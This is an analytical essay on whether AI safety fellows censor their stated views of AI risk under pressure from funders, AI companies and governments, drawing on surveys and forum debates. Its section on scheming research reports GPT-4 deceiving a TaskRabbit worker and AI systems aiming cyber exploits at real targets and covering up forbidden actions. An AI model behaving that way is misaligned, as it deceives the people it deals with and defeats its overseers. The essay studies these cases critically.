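In November 2023, Shibley Telhami and Marc Lynch polled 936 scholars of the Middle East for their Middle East Scholar Barometer. Of those in the US, 82% said they censored themselves when speaking professionally about Israelis and Palestinians. Among assistant professors, who mostly do not yet have tenure, 98% said so. Most of those who censored themselves said they held back criticism of Israel.

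The difference by rank is much larger here than in the general faculty surveys. Assistant professors were 16 points above the whole group, while untenured faculty in FIRE's survey were 6 points above the average when asked about hiding political beliefs to keep their jobs. Rank may matter more when a subject is dangerous for everyone who works on it. But these scholars answered about a month after a war began, and those with the strongest feelings may have been more likely to respond. Fear of the deportation policy can't explain the difference, because the poll came 16 months before it. An assistant professor may well be a citizen, so these figures cannot separate the effect of insecure jobs from that of insecure visas.

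A survey of scientists of Chinese descent comes closer to measuring fear of the state. From 2018 to early 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage under which it prosecuted several academics for failing to disclose ties to China. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed answers from 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at US universities, collected around the time the program ended. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they would now avoid applying for them.

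The NIH researchers Kempner studied kept applying for grants but removed sensitive words from their applications. The Chinese-descent scientists who avoided federal grants feared the paperwork itself, because prosecutors had used errors in grant disclosures as evidence. Doing without federal money made them less dependent on the government, though it presumably kept some of them from doing research they wanted to do.

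The survey had no comparison group of other scientists, and it reached people partly through Chinese American academic networks, where those who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer. It also measured the scientists' fear and plans rather than what they wrote, and someone who fears a mistaken prosecution may still argue freely about AI.

### Has visa vetting reached AI safety researchers?

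In December 2025, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular officers to check H-1B applicants' résumés and LinkedIn profiles for work on content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. Officers were to try to refuse a visa to anyone they found responsible for censoring protected speech in the US. Later that month, the department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including former European commissioner Thierry Breton and leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

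None of the five is an AI safety researcher, and there seems to be no public case of the government refusing a visa to an AI safety researcher under this policy. Most AI safety work doesn't involve moderating what people post. The overlap is largest at AI companies, whose trust and safety teams decide what a chatbot will refuse to discuss. A fellow who had spent a year on such a team and then needed an H-1B might have to explain to a consular officer how that work differs from censorship, but the officer would be asking about her old job, not her opinion of AI risk.

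## What have people in AI safety reported about funders and silence?

People in AI safety have argued in public for years about whether funders make them cautious, mostly on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many AI safety researchers and donors came to the field through it. Some people describe what they saw happen, others describe what they feared would happen, and many do both in the same paragraph.

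### A paper that senior colleagues tried to stop

At the end of 2021, two early-career researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, published a critique of the field that studies existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. They argued that the field lacked a rigorous method and relied too heavily on one outlook, the "techno-utopian approach". About 20 people had reviewed the paper, and the published version was the 28th.

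Cremer wrote that some people who saw her paper with Kemp had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders aligned with effective altruism. Senior scholars told the two in private that anyone who criticized the movement's central figures would be unable to get money from its donors, such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp lost collaborators and mentors in these disputes. Some readers told them that they had independently reached the same conclusions but did not want to be named.

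Cremer and Kemp saw colleagues try to stop a paper and heard the reason from them, but they did not see a funder punish anyone and said they did not know whether the fear was warranted. When they asked the senior scholars for evidence, Cremer found the answers unconvincing, and her own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was more worried that people with influence over junior researchers' funding and posts had believed the threat and acted on it. A junior researcher may then be penalized for criticizing a funder who would not have minded.

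One reader, who had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to join Open Philanthropy, thought the fear was groundless. Open Philanthropy had repeatedly funded the Oxford institute where one of the two worked, and the reader found it inconceivable that the funder would stop because of a single paper. The other's center in Cambridge was not in Open Philanthropy's list of grants, so it had no grant to lose. Another commenter imagined a similar dispute at a charity, in which a director blames the funders because that is easier than telling a new researcher that her work is poor. If this also happens in real life, some warnings about funders may be polite excuses.

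William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, replied that he was sorry the two had needed to worry about funding. He said he would be excited to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas, and promised to consider proposals by the end of January. His reply is evidence that not everyone with access to money wanted critics to keep quiet. But he was responding to a paper that was already public, and his offer did little for someone whose mentor had advised her not to write such a paper.

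### Anonymous accounts and the request for real cases

In early 2023, a programmer who had moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong wrote that people there kept admitting they were reluctant to voice disagreements, most of them because they feared annoying an important funder. The programmer argued that they should speak anyway and accept the consequences, but acknowledged being able to return comfortably to industry as an experienced software engineer, an option many others in the field lacked.

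One commenter replied with an actual case. They had published a critique of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and then applied to an organization that held this view. It rejected them immediately because they were not convinced of longtermism. The commenter did not mind and found the organization kind and professional, but concluded that people who feared losing opportunities had been "more correct than I previously thought". The organization was selecting for agreement rather than retaliating for the critique, but an applicant who had kept quiet about the same doubts might have got further.

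Around the same time, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered a long anonymous critique of effective altruism. He said that Open Philanthropy tried to judge applicants by their accomplishments and proposals, without penalizing them for beliefs it did not share. He said that a lack of "output or proposals that fit our goals" was a much more likely reason for rejection than such beliefs. But he sympathized with people whose work suited only one funder and who felt that their situation was fragile and that they had to be careful.

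Even if Open Philanthropy followed this policy perfectly, researchers' beliefs would still affect who got money. A researcher who decides that the risk from AI is small will probably propose different work, which may not fit the goals of a funder trying to reduce that risk. She might therefore keep her opinion out of the proposal, even though nobody would have held the opinion itself against her.

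Forum moderators banned a commenter for one month after the commenter accused Karnofsky of ignoring critics' fears for their careers. The moderators publicly explained that the commenter had rewritten Karnofsky's statements as insulting things he clearly had not said. The ban was therefore a penalty for tone and did not come from a funder, though a nervous reader might have seen it differently.

In *Why People Use Burner Accounts* (2023), an employee of an organization that received a lot of money from Open Philanthropy defended criticizing funders under a false name. The employee did not claim to know that Open Philanthropy kept a blacklist, but thought that even "a 1-20% chance" made questioning a grant a bad idea. In the earlier example of a fellow who had found a flaw in her mentor's paper, the citizen would speak if she thought the risk was below 12.5%, so estimates within the employee's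 range could lead her either to speak or to stay silent.

The post also shows why anonymous claims are hard to weigh. The employee wrote that Open Philanthropy had bailed out a badly run conference after the event, but withdrew the claim when the organizer replied with approval dates for the grants, all more than two weeks before the conference began. The employee also removed an anecdote about a blacklist at someone's request. The rest was mostly rumor, along with a report that Open Philanthropy had rejected a friend's application for an undergraduate scholarship because the friend was not "truth-seeking enough". We can't tell whether the friend was rejected for their opinions, as the employee suspected, or for weak reasoning.

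Skeptics asked for real cases. One suggested that the fear might be self-reinforcing: some people claim that critics suffer, so others post anonymously, and their anonymity makes the claim look true. This resembles Kuran's model, in which people learn what is safe to say by watching each other. Another skeptic pointed out that people may say they fear professional retaliation when they actually fear looking foolish, because retaliation is a more respectable reason for hiding. This commenter believed that organizations in the movement retaliated about as much as other white-collar employers, but knew of no case that had started with a forum post, only ones involving things like office power struggles or material support for an organization that others disliked.

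### A reprimand over an email

In February 2024, Saulius Šimčikas made a more specific complaint, though it concerned animals rather than AI. He said that managers at the research organization Rethink Priorities had reprimanded him for telling Open Philanthropy in an email that effective altruists should not fund many researchers on wild animal welfare. The pressure he described came from his employer rather than from the funder.

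Grilo (2024) responded with *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing views*, which invited people to report similar experiences. He had publicly disagreed with his employer, which works on preventing famine after disasters. He had felt mild pressure to conform, but he had no trouble renewing his contract, and the employer thanked him for raising the subject. One reader observed that people may feel free to disagree with their employer in their own time but not while doing their job. If so, Šimčikas's managers may have objected to the channel he used as well as the view he expressed.

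### The Good Ventures withdrawal

The best-documented case began in June 2024 with a decision by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Alexander Berger (2024) announced on behalf of Open Philanthropy that the foundation would leave several "sub-causes" that accounted for less than 5% of its yearly giving, and that it did not plan to expand into new causes in the near term. Berger apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk.

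He gave one example of work that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund: research on whether digital minds, such as future AI systems, could deserve moral consideration. He did not list the sub-causes that Good Ventures was leaving. Readers pieced together a list, which included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

Moskovitz gave some of his reasons in the comments. Every cause took energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and he wanted to spend them on fewer causes. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, though he hoped another donor would pay for it.

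He also felt he could not escape responsibility for what grantees did later. People in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney, though he had only made a grant to a group that supported the man years later. A donor who expects such blame has some reason to care what people say, even when his money reaches them through several intermediaries.

Part of the withdrawal seems to have been about speech. Moskovitz objected that rationalists, the community around LessWrong, made room for fringe opinions by judging ideas separately from their associations. He wrote that he could not control the movement's norms but could control "whether I fuel it", and that he no longer wanted to find he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. Of these accounts, this comes closest to a funder withdrawing money because of what people said. But he objected to the speakers a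 community tolerated, and nothing in his comments suggests that he minded anyone's estimate of the risk from AI.

Moskovitz's main critic in the discussion was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Habryka had spent years on projects meant to bring in other donors, and said Open Philanthropy had discouraged them. After a six-month delay, it had told him it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and wanted more funders too.

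Moskovitz said he trusted Habryka's reading of how people at Open Philanthropy felt about the changes more than his own, so he accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. He has since deleted his account, so copies of the discussion show the remark as anonymous, but his own list of comments includes it.

Moskovitz's admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was accepting Habryka's account, not reporting something he had seen himself. The people in question also seem to have been the funder's own employees. The admission shows that Moskovitz found a chilling effect believable, but not how many people it affected or whether any of them were fellows.

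Habryka later went further in a comment he labeled speculative, writing that Open Philanthropy had cut off whole groups of people because of their associations, however good their other work was. He said grantees who wanted to keep their money had to work out for themselves that they should avoid saying anything weird or controversial. Moskovitz had already conceded part of this in the earlier discussion, saying that a more selective approach had failed and "broad strokes" were needed. Another commenter, less bothered by the cuts than Habryka, described a culture of checking with others before saying or doing anything.

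Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy responded in *lukeprog's quick takes* around the end of 2024. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy work. He denied that the limits were nearly as broad as Habryka had claimed, and said his team could find other donors for such projects. He also posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing AI companies, although it turned out that Open Philanthropy had never funded two of the journalists on his list.

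Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics. But he still guessed that criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures could lose someone a grant, because Good Ventures decided which recommendations to fund. Neither man cited a case that would settle the question. Habryka repeated his criticism in a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, which the hosts called one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send a guest but supplied a written reply, and a listener objected that talk of "reputation" oversimplified Moskovitz's reasons.

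On October 1, 2025, Berger announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures was now open to funding research on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case, along with a few smaller areas. He did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. He did not consider the change large because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors.

For a fellow, the timing of a funding cut may matter more than its size. Someone who wanted to study digital minds in the summer of 2024 would have learned that the field's largest funder would not pay for it. The funder reversed that decision more than 15 months later. By then, the fellow would have finished the program and any extension of up to a year, and probably moved to another subject, perhaps for years.

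### More recent reports

AI companies can influence their researchers more directly, because they decide what employees may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The employee said these reviews affected which projects people chose, since few wanted to spend months on work they might not be allowed to publish. The employee had seen the reviews first-hand, but spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. This account covers only OpenAI. Fellows at AI companies may face similar rules, though the companies also want them to publish.

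In 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors for a living, wrote that he had been in strategy meetings where organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is first-hand evidence that grantees try to anticipate their main funder's reaction. But any organization that depends on one large customer would ask the same question, and Lewars does not report whether the answer changed anyone's plans or public statements. His fund works on global health, so the meetings may have had nothing to do with AI. He was also arguing that donors should support alternatives to Coefficient Giving, and he disclosed that his advising work gave him a conflict of interest.

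| Who speaks | What they saw or experienced | What they feared or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Kemp | Colleagues tried to stop a paper | The colleagues feared that funders would retaliate |
| Anonymous employee | A friend's rejection, second-hand | A blacklist |
| Critic of longtermism | A rejection because of the critic's views | – |
| Šimčikas | A reprimand from managers | – |
| Habryka | Funding cuts, discouragement | Critics of Moskovitz may lose grants |
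| Former OpenAI employee | Reviewers screened papers for appearances | Retaliation for speaking to a journalist |
| Lewars | Grantees asked what their funder would think | – |

In most of the concrete incidents, the pressure came from an employer or senior colleagues, who were often trying to please a funder or afraid of offending one. The same may have happened among the economists who dropped flagged words from papers that had no federal grant. If so, a funder's promise to tolerate criticism will have little effect unless mentors and managers believe it.

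### Why are there so few cases?

None of these accounts contains a clear case of a funder punishing an individual researcher for an opinion about AI risk, which is some evidence that it rarely happens. But researchers who keep quiet about their opinions can't be punished for them, and rejected applicants often don't learn the real reason.

A real risk of losing a grant for criticizing a funder could leave no public trace if it frightened enough people into silence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 people have a criticism of their main funder, and each would have a 10% chance of losing a grant by voicing it. Suppose also that only a quarter of those who lost a grant would find out why and say so publicly. Each person who speaks then has a 2.5% chance of producing a documented case. If only 20 people speak, there is a 60% chance that no case becomes public, compared with less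 than 1% if all 200 do.

With only 20 speakers, finding no recorded retaliation is about 1.7 times as likely if the funder never retaliates as if the risk of retaliation is 10%. Someone who began with either belief should therefore change their view only a little.

Most of the speakers also have something at stake. Habryka's organization lost funding, while Karnofsky, Berger and Muehlhauser were defending their employer. Cremer and Kemp were early in their careers, but none of the speakers describes being a fellow on a short stipend. Hardly anyone reports changing a statement about AI risk itself. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* remembered feeling "a little uneasy" about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers, but did not report changing them.

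### Has anyone asked fellows?

There seems to be no published survey of whether AI safety fellows censor themselves. The closest attempt is *“Prestige Tax”* (James-Hartree, 2026), which in April 2026 invited interns, junior researchers and others with less than five years' experience at AI safety organizations to fill in an anonymous four-minute questionnaire. It was meant to find out what they withhold, such as technical disagreements or basic questions, why they withhold it, and how much this matters. No results appear to have been published. The organization behind the questionnaire develops methods to improve discussion in research teams, so it has an interest in finding a problem.

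Grilo's 2024 form was open to anyone and asked for the respondent's name, position, manager and organization. All the questions were optional, but the answers were public, which probably discouraged the people with the most to fear from responding.

Anonymity may not protect grantees in such a small field. A former grantmaker, commenting on Open Philanthropy's dominance, wrote that even anonymous surveys fail to reveal what grantees really think, because a detailed criticism usually makes it obvious which grant it concerns and who is complaining. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy welcomed criticism more than almost any other foundation, but had not seen anyone who depended on its money ask why it had given $70 million to the far richer Gates Foundation, a question that may have had a good answer.

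## Would the pressure push stated views of AI risk up or down?

People in AI safety disagree about which way the pressure would push fellows' stated views. Some have argued that funders want to hear that AI will probably kill everyone, and others that funders prefer moderate estimates. A policymaker who suspects that fellows adjust their views to please a funder should discount their warnings in the first case and their reassurances in the second. Others think the pressure comes mainly from AI companies and protects them from criticism.

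The pressure could push some fellows' stated views up and others' down. Imagine ten fellows who each privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Five have an alarmed mentor and say 30%, and five have a skeptical one and say 10%. A survey would find an average of 20%, even though every fellow had misreported their view.

### Does alarm pay?

A funder that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has a reason to prefer researchers who expect one. But the field could lean toward alarm even if nobody rewarded it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time making the case that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into making the case that it isn't. A colleague in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time critics. People who hear the case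 for AI risk and find it absurd will usually work on something else, so the best case against it may never get written.

This selection of arguments adds to the selection of people described earlier, and it can mislead even a completely honest fellow. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side. Each argument for danger doubles the odds she gives to a catastrophe, and each argument against halves them. If she starts at 50% and hears all twenty, she ends at 50%. If the field has written up only nine of the arguments for danger and three of those against, and she hears only those, she ends at odds of 64 to 1, or about 98%. Real arguments overlap, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

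Sempere also felt some social pressure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had argued that splitting the risk into steps produces estimates that are too low, and people in Sempere's circle expected him to simply accept this. He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to think the risk was higher. He took this as a sign of social incentives, though they may also have heard better arguments there.

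His evidence is personal and fairly old, and he warned that he was largely reacting to a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still holds. His colleague conceded that defenders of evolution had built up a similar stock of arguments against creationists, so having more arguments doesn't show that a side is wrong.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute see a related danger in research on scheming, which means an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want it to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers were delighted, but they hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every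 interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

Some AI studies have similar weaknesses. GPT-4 famously pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing. One chess experiment counted unexpected moves as hacking the game, though they may just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning is a risk because most of the papers come from a small, tight-knit group of people who expect very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they think people should take the danger seriously.

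*Lessons from a Chimp* recounts a history of ape research that suggests how funding could influence these studies, though the paper doesn't test whether it did. After Terrace published his negative results, funders abandoned the subject. A fellow who finds that models don't scheme may worry about losing her next grant, and her mentor and everyone else in the office may worry about theirs. This is an inference from one episode in another field.

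Some of the criticism is also out of date. Summerfield and colleagues objected that models often misbehaved only in contrived stories, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers may have overstated their evidence in 2025, but the danger they described was real.

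### Or did the largest funder pay for calm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks funding rewarded moderate views of AI risk. In December 2025 he wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded and promoted views of AI that were far too relaxed. He cited two reports by its researchers. Ajeya Cotra's, from 2020, gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Joe Carlsmith's put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports were representative and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly these views.

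If he remembers correctly, this is an unusually direct account of a funder telling an applicant which beliefs to address. The instruction may not have changed what anyone believed, since an applicant can argue from a funder's assumptions without sharing them. But a new fellow who read the proposal might think the applicant shared them.

Yudkowsky asked people with inside knowledge to correct him. He wanted evidence from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that people who thought AI was nearer or deadlier had controlled substantial amounts of money. He said that tolerance of dissent in conversation would not count.

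Several people replied that much of the staff had thought so. One said that many put the risk above 10% and the median date less than 30 years away, and that most AI safety money went to work aimed at such scenarios. Another had found Carlsmith's low estimate silly and thought most AI risk grantmakers at the time had higher ones. A third said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually good returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. If so, the advisers probably believed progress would be that fast, since people have little reason to bet their own money on a view they only pretend to hold.

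Tom Davidson's analysis for Open Philanthropy of how quickly AI could take off pointed toward shorter timelines. It came out two months after ChatGPT, when such views had become easier to defend, but ordinary review seems to explain the timing. An engineer who worked on the analysis said that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results. Even so, an outsider in the summer of 2022 could read Cotra's estimate of 2050 but not Davidson's faster scenario.

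Some people kept quiet deliberately, but not because they depended on a funder. One commenter described a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

These replies suggest that Open Philanthropy's published reports expressed less worry about AI risk than many of its staff felt. A fellow trying to please the funder might have known its views only from the reports, and so toned down her fears when many of the staff shared them. However, the replies are recollections, mostly from people defending colleagues or their own past work, and none breaks down grants by the views of the people who approved them.

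Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about effective altruists in Oxford. But in a private exercise there in 2017, eight researchers had each independently drawn a curve of when they expected AI to match humans. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle.

People could also underestimate AI without any encouragement from Open Philanthropy. In 2022, superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, predicted that the most expensive AI training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra's report had forecast a billion-dollar run by 2025. If the superforecasters had wanted to agree with Open Philanthropy, they should have given much higher numbers. Yudkowsky replied that they may have sensed which direction of disagreement the funder would welcome, and he cited an essay contest as evidence.

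### What the worldview contest rewarded

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for six essays that could influence its views on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043, and how likely people were to lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. AGI is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Entrants could argue for higher or lower probabilities. Yudkowsky says all the money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk.

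The list of winners in Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, is consistent with his description. One of the two $50,000 winners argued that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. The other denied that evolution gives evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its good behavior. Two smaller prizes went to essays titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. These four essays received $162,500, or 72% of the money. The other two winning essays were about ways of estimating the risk, and neither title suggests that AI is nearer or more dangerous than Open Philanthropy thought.

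Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament on existential risk, in which superforecasters were much less worried about AI than the specialists. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

But the list of winners doesn't show why the judges chose them. If half of the strong essays had argued for less worry, the chance that all six winners would do so is 1.6% (0.5⁶), and if 80% had, it is 26%. The announcement doesn't give the number of the 135 entries that argued for less worry, but an open call to challenge a funder known for worrying about AI may have attracted mostly skeptics. Schukraft adds that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

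Open Philanthropy's contest paid people to say the funder was too worried, which is evidence against the idea that it paid only for alarm. Yudkowsky sees these critics as flatterers. He thinks the funder was already too calm and rewarded people who urged it to be calmer still. Karnofsky wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who was highly confident about AI takeover in either direction, with odds under 10% or over 90%. The contest gave prizes to some views with odds under 10% and, as far as the titles show, to none with odds over 90%.

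A fellow reading the results could conclude that a well-argued case for less worry might earn her up to $50,000. She would learn much less about whether an essay arguing for more worry could hurt her, because losing a contest isn't a punishment.

### Do people soften their fears for politicians?

Some people may understate the danger of AI because they think officials will otherwise dismiss them. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official where Soares urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest said things like AI could help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

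Soares also criticizes the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. It would essentially have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens human extinction. He thinks politicians mistook the bill for ordinary industry regulation because its demands were too mild for such a danger. One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that an even milder bill might have passed.

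Soares argues that bluntness works, citing reactions to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which says that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, including some who praised the book in private. A fellow as blunt as Soares might win over such an official without seeing any public sign of it.

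Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted part of this. He said that the field's disagreement over whether the risk is 25% or over 90% had not made anyone he knew lack the courage of their convictions in front of officials. Another commenter pointed out that people might still hold back for other reasons. Shlegeris also thought the people behind SB 1047 would happily say it was ridiculous that AI companies had so few constraints to "mitigate extreme risks". Soares called even that wording cowardly, since "risks" makes a likely disaster sound remote. So Shlegeris and Soares partly disagree about what counts as holding back.

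A cautious statement can also be sincere. One commenter said that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly just demand a halt to AI, because a badly planned halt could make some outcomes much worse. But someone in the same discussion admitted to sometimes not mentioning that they wished companies would stop building such systems.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy says that, going by his own reasoning alone, he has thought since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or be severely disempowered. He is more agnostic once he takes other people's judgment into account. He attributes his disagreement with Yudkowsky mostly to different views of how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and less to social pressure. He also wants people who agree with Yudkowsky to argue their case "loudly and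 repeatedly".

This is some evidence that one senior grantmaker would not mind alarm, though he was speaking for himself, not for Open Philanthropy. It also shows how a fellow could adjust her stated views without lying. If she arrives at 60% from her own arguments and 25% after deferring to others, she can truthfully give either number, depending on who is asking.

### What do company staff leave out?

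The former OpenAI employee who said publication review affected which projects people chose also said, according to Transformer, that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind described self-censorship more recently in an online debate. The researcher guessed that large companies let staff appear on podcasts partly because they trust them not to say anything a journalist could turn into a damaging headline. Jargon reduces that risk, because "self exfiltration" sounds duller than "escape the data center". Company communications staff often insist on the right to edit the recording. The researcher tried to say only true things and avoided topics on which the company allowed nothing worthwhile to be said, but conceded that listeners to a recent interview might draw the wrong conclusions.

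The researcher thought someone who broke these rules would probably lose permission to speak to the media, and would risk being fired only if they broke them again after being told not to. That makes L, what the speaker stands to lose, much smaller than a job. The researcher still thought silence was worth it, because staff could make the company's systems safer from the inside and interviews were a small part of their influence.

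A critic in the debate replied that staff who think the race to superintelligence is insane, and want the world to stop, should not give cheerful interviews that leave this out. Companies point to their safety researchers to justify continuing, so a researcher's silence can look like approval. The critic suggested that staff briefly mention their wish for a stop in every interview, or else resign and explain why. The critic also noted that an Anthropic researcher had apparently said such things and kept the job. The DeepMind researcher doubted that even mass resignations would achieve much, because companies could relabel other work on controlling their models as alignment research.

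Fellows may learn these habits before a company employs them. In a 2026 survey, one AI safety leader said that most existing fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", meaning the AI companies. A fellow who hopes to join one of these companies has some reason to speak as its staff do.

Company ties may not lower a fellow's stated estimate of AI risk. Transformer points out that AI companies' leaders warn of catastrophe, then present their own safety work as the answer. A fellow could therefore repeat the warning without annoying a future employer. She would be more likely to avoid saying that the employer is making things worse or should stop.

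The same pressure could come from foundations whose donors have invested in AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a halt to AI development could cost them money, as it could the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody has reported either man opposing a halt for that reason.

### How widely do the leaders disagree?

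In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked leaders in the field how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median answer was 25%, and the middle half fell between 14 and 50%. Nine of the 59 people gave 70% or more, and the full range was 5 to 95%. A fellow can therefore find a respected leader who agrees with almost any number in that range, which should weaken the pressure to match the whole field, though she may still feel pressure to match her mentor.

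Nobody at the summit gave an estimate below 5%. In the forecasting tournament that won the $75,000 prize, estimates of extinction from AI alone by 2100 ranged from roughly one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the most extreme tenth. The tournament's question was narrower, so lower answers were to be expected. But the absence of low estimates at the summit also fits Sempere's argument that skeptics go elsewhere.

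We can't tell from the summit survey whether fellows adjust the views they state. The respondents were leaders, who often hire fellows or advise the fellows' funders, and the survey did not compare their public estimates with private ones. The organizers published only the answers of people who agreed to share them. One critic said the organizers had invited people largely because they shared a particular cluster of beliefs, and had highlighted memos arguing for some of the priorities the survey later covered. With 59 respondents, the average of 34% also has a margin of error of about 6 points, so we couldn't detect a small distortion.

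### What do fellows study?

Funders may influence what fellows study more than what they conclude. *SPAR Spring 2026* lists more than 130 projects from SPAR, a program that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. About 58 are on alignment, evaluating models and keeping them under control, 45 on policy, 21 on security and 18 on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Biosecurity has 11, philosophy of AI seven and AI welfare six. These add up to 166, so some projects must be counted more than once.

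We can't infer from the topics alone which way the conclusions lean, since a fellow who tests a model for scheming may find none. No heading is specifically about the possibility that the field overestimates the risk, although a project on that question could fit under strategy or philosophy.

Applicants study these project lists closely. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes applying for fellowships, mostly without success, and reading many projects to guess what senior researchers think. Garg collected and labeled projects from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in December 2026 to see which research directions the field favors. An applicant who reads the lists this way can learn, before meeting a mentor, which interests to display.

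Interpretability research may show whether research topics follow funders' priorities. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Smith and colleagues (2025) then announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. If company priorities drive what fellows study, fellows' projects should soon shift toward practical problems too.

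Stated views may not change quickly. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. Current projects may therefore reflect what funders wanted years ago, or funders may be following researchers.

| Funder type | Expected direction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
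|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation worried about catastrophe | Up | Sempere on missing counterarguments; Summerfield and colleagues on a tight-knit field | Open Philanthropy gave prizes to less worried essays |
| Foundation whose published estimates are moderate | Down | Yudkowsky's recollection of what staff told MIRI; the contest winners | Former insiders say many staff were more worried than the reports |
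| AI company | Less criticism of the company; no clear effect on estimates of the risk | The former OpenAI employee and the DeepMind researcher | Company leaders warn of catastrophe themselves; no direct reports from fellows |
| Donor with large AI investments | Fewer calls to halt AI development | Chen suspects large investments | No reported case of such a donor objecting |
| Government | Unclear | Staff of a UK government institute criticized scheming research | One paper, and none of it about fellows |

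## How could self-censorship among fellows be measured?

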